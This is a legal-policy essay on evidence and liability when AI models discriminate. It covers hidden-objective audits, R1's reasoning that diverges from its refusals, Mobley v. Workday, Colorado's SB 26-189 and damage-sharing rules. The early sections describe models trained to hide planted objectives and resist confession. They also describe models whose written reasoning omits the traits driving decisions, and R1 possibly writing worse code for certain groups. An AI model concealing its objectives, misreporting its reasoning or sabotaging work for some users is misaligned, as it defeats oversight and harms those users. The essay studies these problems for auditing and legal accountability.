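| What the auditor could use | Access to activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that gives the model many different texts to continue | No | 58.0% |
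| Chat, plus a tool that has the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that supplies the first words of the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an edit meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use activations. They required control over the exact text that the model continued, which public weights allow but a chat app normally does not. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three points on models with stronger training against confessing. The edit for honesty did worst, partly because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

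People with full access have done better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), three of four human teams found an objective planted in a model. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. The exercise involved only one model.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Even with ten guesses, an auditor using the best tool in AuditBench failed 42% of the time. The researchers also warn that behaviors planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Because someone planted every behavior on purpose, these exercises don't test whether an auditor can tell deliberate behavior from accidental behavior.

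### R1's written reasoning as evidence

The reasoning R1 produces before an answer can look like evidence that it discriminated or evidence that it didn't, depending on what the reasoning contains. In one case reported by CrowdStrike, R1 called Falun Gong "a sensitive group", noted that "the user is asking for technical help", decided to focus on the technical side and planned the code, but then refused. The reasoning shows that R1 had represented the group as sensitive, but it can't fully explain the refusal because it led towards helping the user.

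Other tests have found the same kind of mismatch. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese about 646 topics that had been censored in China. For 72 of them, R1's reasoning addressed the topic but its answer contained none of the key terms. This never happened with the 20 uncontroversial topics they also tested. Unlike CrowdStrike, the researchers used DeepSeek's own API, so a filter outside the model might have caused some of these cases.

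Missing reasoning can be misleading too. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that the Llama-based version of R1 often stopped reasoning almost immediately when it refused a question. The short reasoning and the refusals probably had a common cause, rather than one causing the other, because the model refused only three of 100 questions when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning.

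If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a trait, that is especially poor evidence that the model ignored it. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either one. An employer therefore cannot clear a hiring model of discrimination by producing neutral-sounding explanations. R1's published reasoning contains no plan to write bad code, but for the same reason, that is weak evidence of why the code was insecure.

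Reasoning that mentions the group is still a useful lead. An expert can test it by deleting the sentence that calls Falun Gong sensitive, letting R1 continue from the edited text and counting the refusals. If refusals become much rarer, the sentence was part of the cause. If the rate stays the same, R1 was responding to something its reasoning only partly described.

### Why a network cannot show intent

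Suppose that removing the direction for Uyghurs from R1 brings the flaw rate down to the baseline, and that adding it to neutral prompts raises the rate. Suppose also that the expert repeats the test on V3-Base and finds no effect. These results would imply that the trait drives the output and that this began after pretraining. Several explanations would still fit, although further tests could rule some out.

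| Rival explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The edit disrupts R1 in general | Remove unrelated directions of the same size |
| The edit makes R1 ignore every detail about the customer | Check whether R1 can still identify the customer, and try the same edit for an uncontroversial group |
| R1 reacts to political sensitivity, which overlaps with its representation of Uyghurs | Remove the direction for political sensitivity but keep the one for Uyghurs |
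| R1 learned from fine-tuning data in which code for the group was worse | See whether the flaws remain after the political direction is gone, then examine the data |

Ordinary safety training is another possible explanation, at least for the refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compared the directions for political sensitivity and for harmful requests, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In a small version of R1 built on a Qwen model, the overlap never exceeded 0.06. This suggests that the small model's political refusals do not simply come from the mechanism that makes it refuse dangerous requests, but the full R1 may be different. Such measurements need many examples. In Yi-1.5-9B, the measured overlap was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120 pairs.

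No test of this kind can show what DeepSeek's staff intended, because the weights record only the effects of training. A model could end up with the same direction in the same layer whether its developer ordered worse code for Uyghurs or caused it by accident. Investigators can use checkpoints to narrow down when the model began to use the trait, and so whose instructions and messages to request. Evidence of what those people intended has to come from documents or testimony.

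A model's behavior can closely match a government's priorities without the cause being known. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also refused requests to help organize collective action more often than requests to help with criticism, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. Research on Chinese censorship has found a similar focus on collective action, so general caution is an unlikely explanation. But Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which part of the models' development produced the pattern.

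Internal evidence can still affect an intent claim indirectly. If a model inserted one particular exploitable flaw only for a precise list of organizations, it would be hard to believe this was an accident. A sound report of such evidence would also put the developer on notice, as a good paired test would.

### Getting the evidence into court

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert testimony in a US federal court must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that judges can ask about a method. The list is flexible, and a method does not have to pass every item.

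| Question from *Daubert* | How an edit to a model's activations does |
|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Well, if they have the weights |
| Has it been through peer review? | Partly, because journals and conferences have published related work but much of the field appears first as preprints |
| What is its error rate? | Poorly, because nobody has measured one for discrimination cases |
| Do standards control its use? | Poorly, because experts choose their own prompts, layers and strength of edit |
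| Do experts generally accept it? | As a research method, yes, though they disagree about how much a result proves |

A judge would probably admit evidence from a careful edit to R1, since the other side could download the weights and repeat the edit. Evidence from a probe without an intervention would be easier to exclude because it does not show whether the model used the trait. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who concludes that DeepSeek intended the flaws because a direction in the model raises the flaw rate has left such a gap. Some state courts, including New York's, ask mainly whether specialists generally accept the method, which could be harder to show in a field this new.

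Rule 702 applies to experts, which leaves a gap when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness. For example, an employer might present an automated audit that found no bias without calling anyone who can explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would have required machine-generated evidence of this kind to meet the same standard as expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the federal advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

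In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant and that the committee planned a small conference on it for the fall. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

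Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes a different solution, proposed by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. The hearsay rules generally stop a witness from repeating what another person said outside court to prove that it was true. Bellin would extend them to statements by AI, with the usual exceptions. Under that rule, a claimant who offered R1's written reasoning to prove why it refused would have to find an exception, and might argue that R1's words count as DeepSeek's own. She would not need an exception to prove the refusal itself, because that is the conduct she is suing over.

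### What an expert report should contain

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* ranks internal evidence in four levels. The weakest is a probe that separates the prompts it was trained on. A probe that works on new topics is better, and an intervention that changes the model's behavior is better still. The strongest evidence also includes a study of how the intervention fails. A report for a court should reach the top level and include:

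- the exact model version, system prompt and settings, with proof that they match those in the dispute
- a paired test showing a real difference in the model's output, before any work on activations
- prompts for finding the trait's direction that are separate from those used to test it, and enough of them (the same study recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs when comparing directions)
- results from both removing and adding the direction, alongside unrelated directions as controls
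- every layer, feature and strength of edit that the expert tried, including those that had no effect
- a human check of any automated scoring, since AI judges in that study reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did
- the edit's effect on the model's general ability, with examples of edited answers
- the method's success rate on models with a known cause, including some in which the behavior arose by accident
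- the rival explanations that the expert tested, and those that remain
- a conclusion about what drives the output and when that began, with no opinion on what anyone intended.

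## Dividing liability when the cause is mixed or never found

A court can hear the best available expert evidence and still not know why a model treated a group worse. It may also find several causes, each traceable to a different company. Either way, it has to decide which companies are liable and how much each should pay. The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that employers use to screen job applicants.

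### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's software and been rejected every time. Once he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests nobody had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

The federal employment statutes apply mainly to employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the traditional employer's task of rejecting applicants. Lin saw no legal difference between delegating this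 task to a person and delegating it to software. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to remove every applicant over 40. The spreadsheet maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer what would happen if a vendor secretly designed a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it didn't know. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

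The judge dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because Mobley had argued only that it knew of its tools' effects. He can ask to revive that claim if he finds evidence of intent in discovery. His disparate impact claims went ahead, and they do not depend on what caused the disparity. The plaintiffs do blame skewed data, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. They accuse Workday of training its AI on employers' existing workforces, so that it favors people like current employees. Workday disputes this.

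In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action, a lawsuit that people can join together, for applicants aged 40 and over. It covers those whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that any bias might come from individual employers' preferences. Lin answered in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the plaintiffs could use common evidence to show how much of the disparity came from employers and how much from Workday's algorithms. Applicants could therefore join before anyone had established the source of any bias. Workday could still show later that its AI does not work the same way for everyone.

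The plaintiffs later added claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that this law did not protect people outside California applying for jobs outside the state, but in June 2026 Lin allowed the claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday also argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that Lin rejected this too, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a case about a company that ran medical checks on job applicants. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs can therefore pursue Workday under California law without proving that any particular employer broke the law.

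The age claim is also vulnerable because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue over disparate impact under the age discrimination statute. Lin disagrees, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. An appeals court could still reverse her after the case ends.

### Workday's November filings

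In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments, on which the court has not yet ruled:

- Two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
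- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.
- There is no evidence that the AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age collective.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from discovery do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not.

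The argument about different tools is serious. If every customer's version behaves differently, a gap measured across all of them may not show much about any one employer's version, and applicants might have to sue separately. The argument matters less for deciding who pays, because two of the features came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

The comparison between employers is weaker than it looks because most applications fail whether or not an employer uses AI. According to figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one offer for every 13 applications. Rejections from both groups of employers are therefore to be expected. A better test would compare rejection rates by age at the same employers before and after they switched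 a feature on.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins both, the individual plaintiffs can still pursue their own claims, but few of the other applicants could afford to.

### Colorado divides liability by fault

Lin has not had to divide damages between Workday and its customers, because the employers are not defendants. Colorado now has a statute for such a division, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions on or after January 1, 2027, in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. According to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026), the bill replaces a contested 2024 AI law and comes while federal courts are reviewing how far states can regulate AI.

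The act gives victims no new right to sue, so they must sue under existing discrimination laws. If such a claim succeeds and AI materially influenced the decision, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer "based on their relative fault for the violation". The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A developer could try to protect itself by approving only a few uses, but this would not help if it advertised others.

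A company cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to another company, so a large vendor can't require a restaurant to pay the vendor's share. Companies can still buy insurance. A deployer can also agree to protect a developer from claims over uses the developer never intended, as long as the developer supplied the documentation the act requires.

Some of the act's other rules will help claimants identify the companies involved. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain what part the AI played and how to request the system's name, version and developer. Both companies must keep the records needed to show that they complied with the act, such as version numbers and change logs, for at least three years. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on these notices and on human review of decisions. The act does not require rules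 on how to measure relative fault, so judges may have to work that out themselves.

Dividing liability by fault is useful when causes combine. Suppose a hiring model marks down Uyghur applicants only because the developer trained it for political loyalty and the employer told it to consider each applicant's background. A rejected applicant would have got the job if either company had acted differently. Each company therefore caused the whole loss, so a court can't divide the damages by how much each one caused, but it can still compare how badly they behaved.

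A mixed cause can also affect whether the claimant wins at all. Under Title VII, someone alleging intentional discrimination needs to show only that the protected trait was one motivating factor. The employer can then avoid damages by proving it would have made the same decision anyway. Section 1981, the law most likely to cover a paid coding service, is stricter. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the claimant must show she would not have suffered the loss but for her race. A Uyghur business whose code would have been insecure anyway would lose under that test, even if there was a directive to harm it.

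### A $100,000 example

Suppose a hiring model wrongly costs an applicant $100,000, and the evidence leaves three possible causes. The court estimates how likely each cause is and decides how it would divide the fault if that cause were the true one. If the cause was a directive, it came from the developer, but the deployer would still bear some fault for failing to test the model. All the figures are invented.

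| | Directive | Skewed data | Model inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| Developer's fault | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Deployer's fault | 10% | 40% | 50% |

No single cause is more likely than not. If the applicant must prove a particular cause, she recovers nothing, even though both companies are at fault whichever cause is correct.

The court could instead weight the developer's fault under each cause by the probability of that cause:

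0.20 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.625

The developer would pay $62,500 and the deployer $37,500. This split would be wrong in any single case, because the developer's correct share is $90,000, $60,000 or $50,000, but over many similar cases the developer would pay the right total. Courts in many states already base damages on probability when a doctor's late diagnosis reduces a patient's chance of survival, but they rarely do so in discrimination cases.

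A judge who doesn't want to use an average could divide the damages according to the most likely cause, skewed data, and charge the developer $60,000. A more cautious judge could charge it $50,000, since it is at least half at fault whatever the cause. These amounts are close because the developer's share of the fault is similar under the two likelier causes.

Moving ten percentage points of probability from model inference to a directive adds only $4,000 to the developer's share. Finding the cause for certain would raise that share by at most $27,500 or lower it by at most $12,500. A $50,000 investigation would therefore not be worthwhile just to divide this award, although it might be if thousands of applicants had the same claim or someone needed to repair the model.

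Weighted sharing is suitable for compensation but not for punishment. A 20% chance that the developer ordered the discrimination does not justify making it pay 20% of the punitive damages. The applicant would have to prove that the developer gave the order to get any punitive damages for it.

### When one company cannot pay

Relative fault works well if every company at fault can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the applicant collects only the deployer's $37,500. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can normally try to recover the other's share. *Generative Discrimination* (2024), by Philipp Hacker and colleagues, proposes joint and several liability for generative AI.

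| Rule | She collects if both can pay | She collects if only the deployer can pay |
|---|---|---|
| She must prove one cause | $0 | $0 |
| Relative fault alone | $100,000 | $37,500 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Joint and several liability is attractive when the cause is unknown because the applicant can be paid before the companies finish arguing about it. But a deployer with little of the blame may have to pay the full damages. Some states compromise. In Texas, for example, a defendant generally owes the whole amount only if it is more than 50% responsible, so this deployer would owe only its share.

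SB 26-189 does not create joint and several liability, but it leaves in place whatever existing law allows. Colorado ended joint liability for most injury claims in 1986, except for defendants who deliberately act together. It is unclear whether courts will treat discrimination claims the same way.

An employer held liable for a vendor's model may have no federal right to recover the vendor's share. An attorney quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) warned that the EEOC would hold employers liable for their vendors' mistakes. The EEOC has since retreated from disparate impact, but applicants can still sue employers. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), an airline that had underpaid its female flight attendants wanted the unions that had agreed to those wages to share the cost. The Supreme Court held that Title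 VII gives employers no right to such contributions. An employer that loses a Title VII case over a vendor's model would therefore have to rely on its contract or state law to recover from the vendor, and Colorado limits what the contract can do.

### Can a company blame the AI?

If the cause is model inference, both companies may argue that the model acted by itself and that neither is responsible. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under Colorado's act, using AI in a covered decision is no defense to liability. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims since October 1, 2026.

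In the $100,000 example, there is a 35% probability that model inference was the cause. If a court using weighted shares let the companies assign that share to the model, the applicant would bear $35,000 of the loss. The developer would pay $45,000 and the deployer $20,000. Under the California rule, the two companies would also have to pay that $35,000 between them.

But the California rule only removes the defense that the model acted by itself. The applicant still has to prove her claim, and the companies can still dispute causation, blame each other, or argue that no careful company would have foreseen the harm. In a negligence case, a developer might escape liability with that last argument. The rule matters more for claims that don't require foreseeability, such as disparate impact and strict product liability.

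### Rules for causes that nobody can identify

A court can sometimes identify who is responsible for a defect without knowing what caused it. Whatever made R1 write worse code in CrowdStrike's tests happened during DeepSeek's training or earlier, so a court could hold DeepSeek strictly liable for a defect. Courts need a special rule only if different companies would be responsible for the possible causes, or if the claim depends on which cause is correct.

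**A court can hold every careless party liable.** In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns toward Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable for the whole injury when neither could.

This rule would suit a case in which an employer and a developer both failed to test for bias, and neither could tell whether the employer's system prompt or the developer's training had caused it. But the rule applies only if every defendant was careless. The bias in the smaller, Llama-based version of R1, for example, might have come from Meta or from DeepSeek. Unless Meta had also been careless, the rule would not make it pay for DeepSeek's mistakes. Courts also normally want everyone who might have caused the harm to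 be a defendant, as both hunters were.

**A court can divide liability by market share.** Judith Sindell developed a tumor that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills.

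An applicant rejected by many employers might use this rule if she can't tell which vendor's model scored her. But hiring models can discriminate at different rates. Suppose model A screens 60% of applicants and wrongly rejects an extra 2% of one group, while model B screens the other 40% and wrongly rejects an extra 10%. Dividing damages by market share would make A's developer pay 60%, although A caused only 23% of the wrongful rejections (1.2 out of 5.2). A court could use 23% instead if it had good paired tests of both models. Better records would usually make the rule unnecessary, since an employer should know which software it bought.

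**The company that could have prevented the harm most cheaply pays.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It is useful here because a court can compare the costs of precautions without knowing what caused the harm. Suppose a developer could test a model for $200,000 and share the results with 1,000 deployers, while each deployer would spend $5,000 to run its own test. The developer's test costs $200 per deployer, so the developer should pay if the model discriminates in ordinary use.

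The answer changes if the problem appears only with one deployer's settings, because the developer can't test every prompt its customers might write. A company that tells R1 its client is "run by Uyghurs" can prevent the problem by deleting those words, but it will do so only if it knows they matter. This approach therefore favors holding the developer liable for harm that occurs before anyone publishes a warning, and shifts more of the liability to deployers afterward.

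**The company without records pays.** If a company failed to keep records it should have kept, a court could assume they would have pointed to the cause most damaging to that company. In the $100,000 example, a developer that deleted its fine-tuning data would pay $90,000, as if investigators had found a directive. This would give companies a stronger incentive to keep records than the current federal rule on lost electronic evidence, which spares those that were merely careless. Legislators would probably have to create the new rule.

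The rule would be unfair if nobody had told the company what to keep. Colorado's three-year record-keeping requirement partly solves this, but it covers version numbers and change logs and doesn't expressly cover training data. The rule also doesn't settle cases where both companies lost their records. A sensible court would then return to the weighted shares.

### An open model from a foreign developer

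Suppose an employer in Denver downloads R1, builds a hiring tool with it and uses the tool to reject a Uyghur applicant. She wins a discrimination claim for $100,000, and the court estimates the same probabilities and shares of fault as before. DeepSeek would owe $62,500, but the applicant may never be able to collect it. An American court might decide that offering a free download doesn't give it jurisdiction over DeepSeek, and Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American money judgments. The employer also has no contract in which DeepSeek promised to help.

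SB 26-189 may not apply to DeepSeek either. The act covers only developers that do business in Colorado. It also excludes the maker of a component if another company builds the component into a hiring system without the maker's actual knowledge, and DeepSeek does not normally know what people do with its weights. The employer would not count as a developer, because it built the tool only for itself. If the act does not cover DeepSeek, the employer would be the only company to which the court could assign fault.

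That could help the applicant, because the employer might owe the full $100,000 if no other company counts. But Colorado's general rules on injury claims let a defendant blame someone who is not in court, which reduces what the claimant can collect. If a judge applied those rules here, the employer would owe $37,500.

The other rules lead to very different results when the employer is the only company the applicant can reach.

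| Rule | What the employer would pay | When |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of one cause | $0 | If her claim depends on the cause |
| Relative fault, counting DeepSeek's share | $37,500 | If the court can blame an absent company |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | If state law allows it |
| *Summers v. Tice* | $100,000 | If the employer was careless and the court excuses DeepSeek's absence |
| Market share | $0 | Always, since the employer did not sell the model |
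| Cheapest prevention | $100,000 | If the employer could have avoided the harm more cheaply than DeepSeek |
| Missing records | $50,000 | If the employer lost its logs, and the court assumes the cause worst for it |

The case for making the employer pay everything is that it chose R1. It could have read about the insecure code, tested the public weights with different names or bought a model from a company it could sue. The applicant could do none of these things. If she can collect only $37,500, she bears most of the cost of the employer's decision to use a supplier that no court can easily reach.

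The main objection is that the employer would pay for faults it did not create and perhaps could not find. A small business might test 50 résumés and still miss a real gap. Full liability would also make free models more expensive to use and could push businesses toward a few large vendors, whose private models are harder for outsiders to test.

A legislature could limit the employer's liability to its own share if the employer had run a reasonable test for the group concerned and kept the results. This would reward careful employers, but the applicant would still be $62,500 short. Requiring insurance would protect her better. The employer would pay a premium instead of risking a ruinous award. An insurer that covers many employers could afford to test R1 properly, and it could charge less to those that keep ethnicity out of the prompt.
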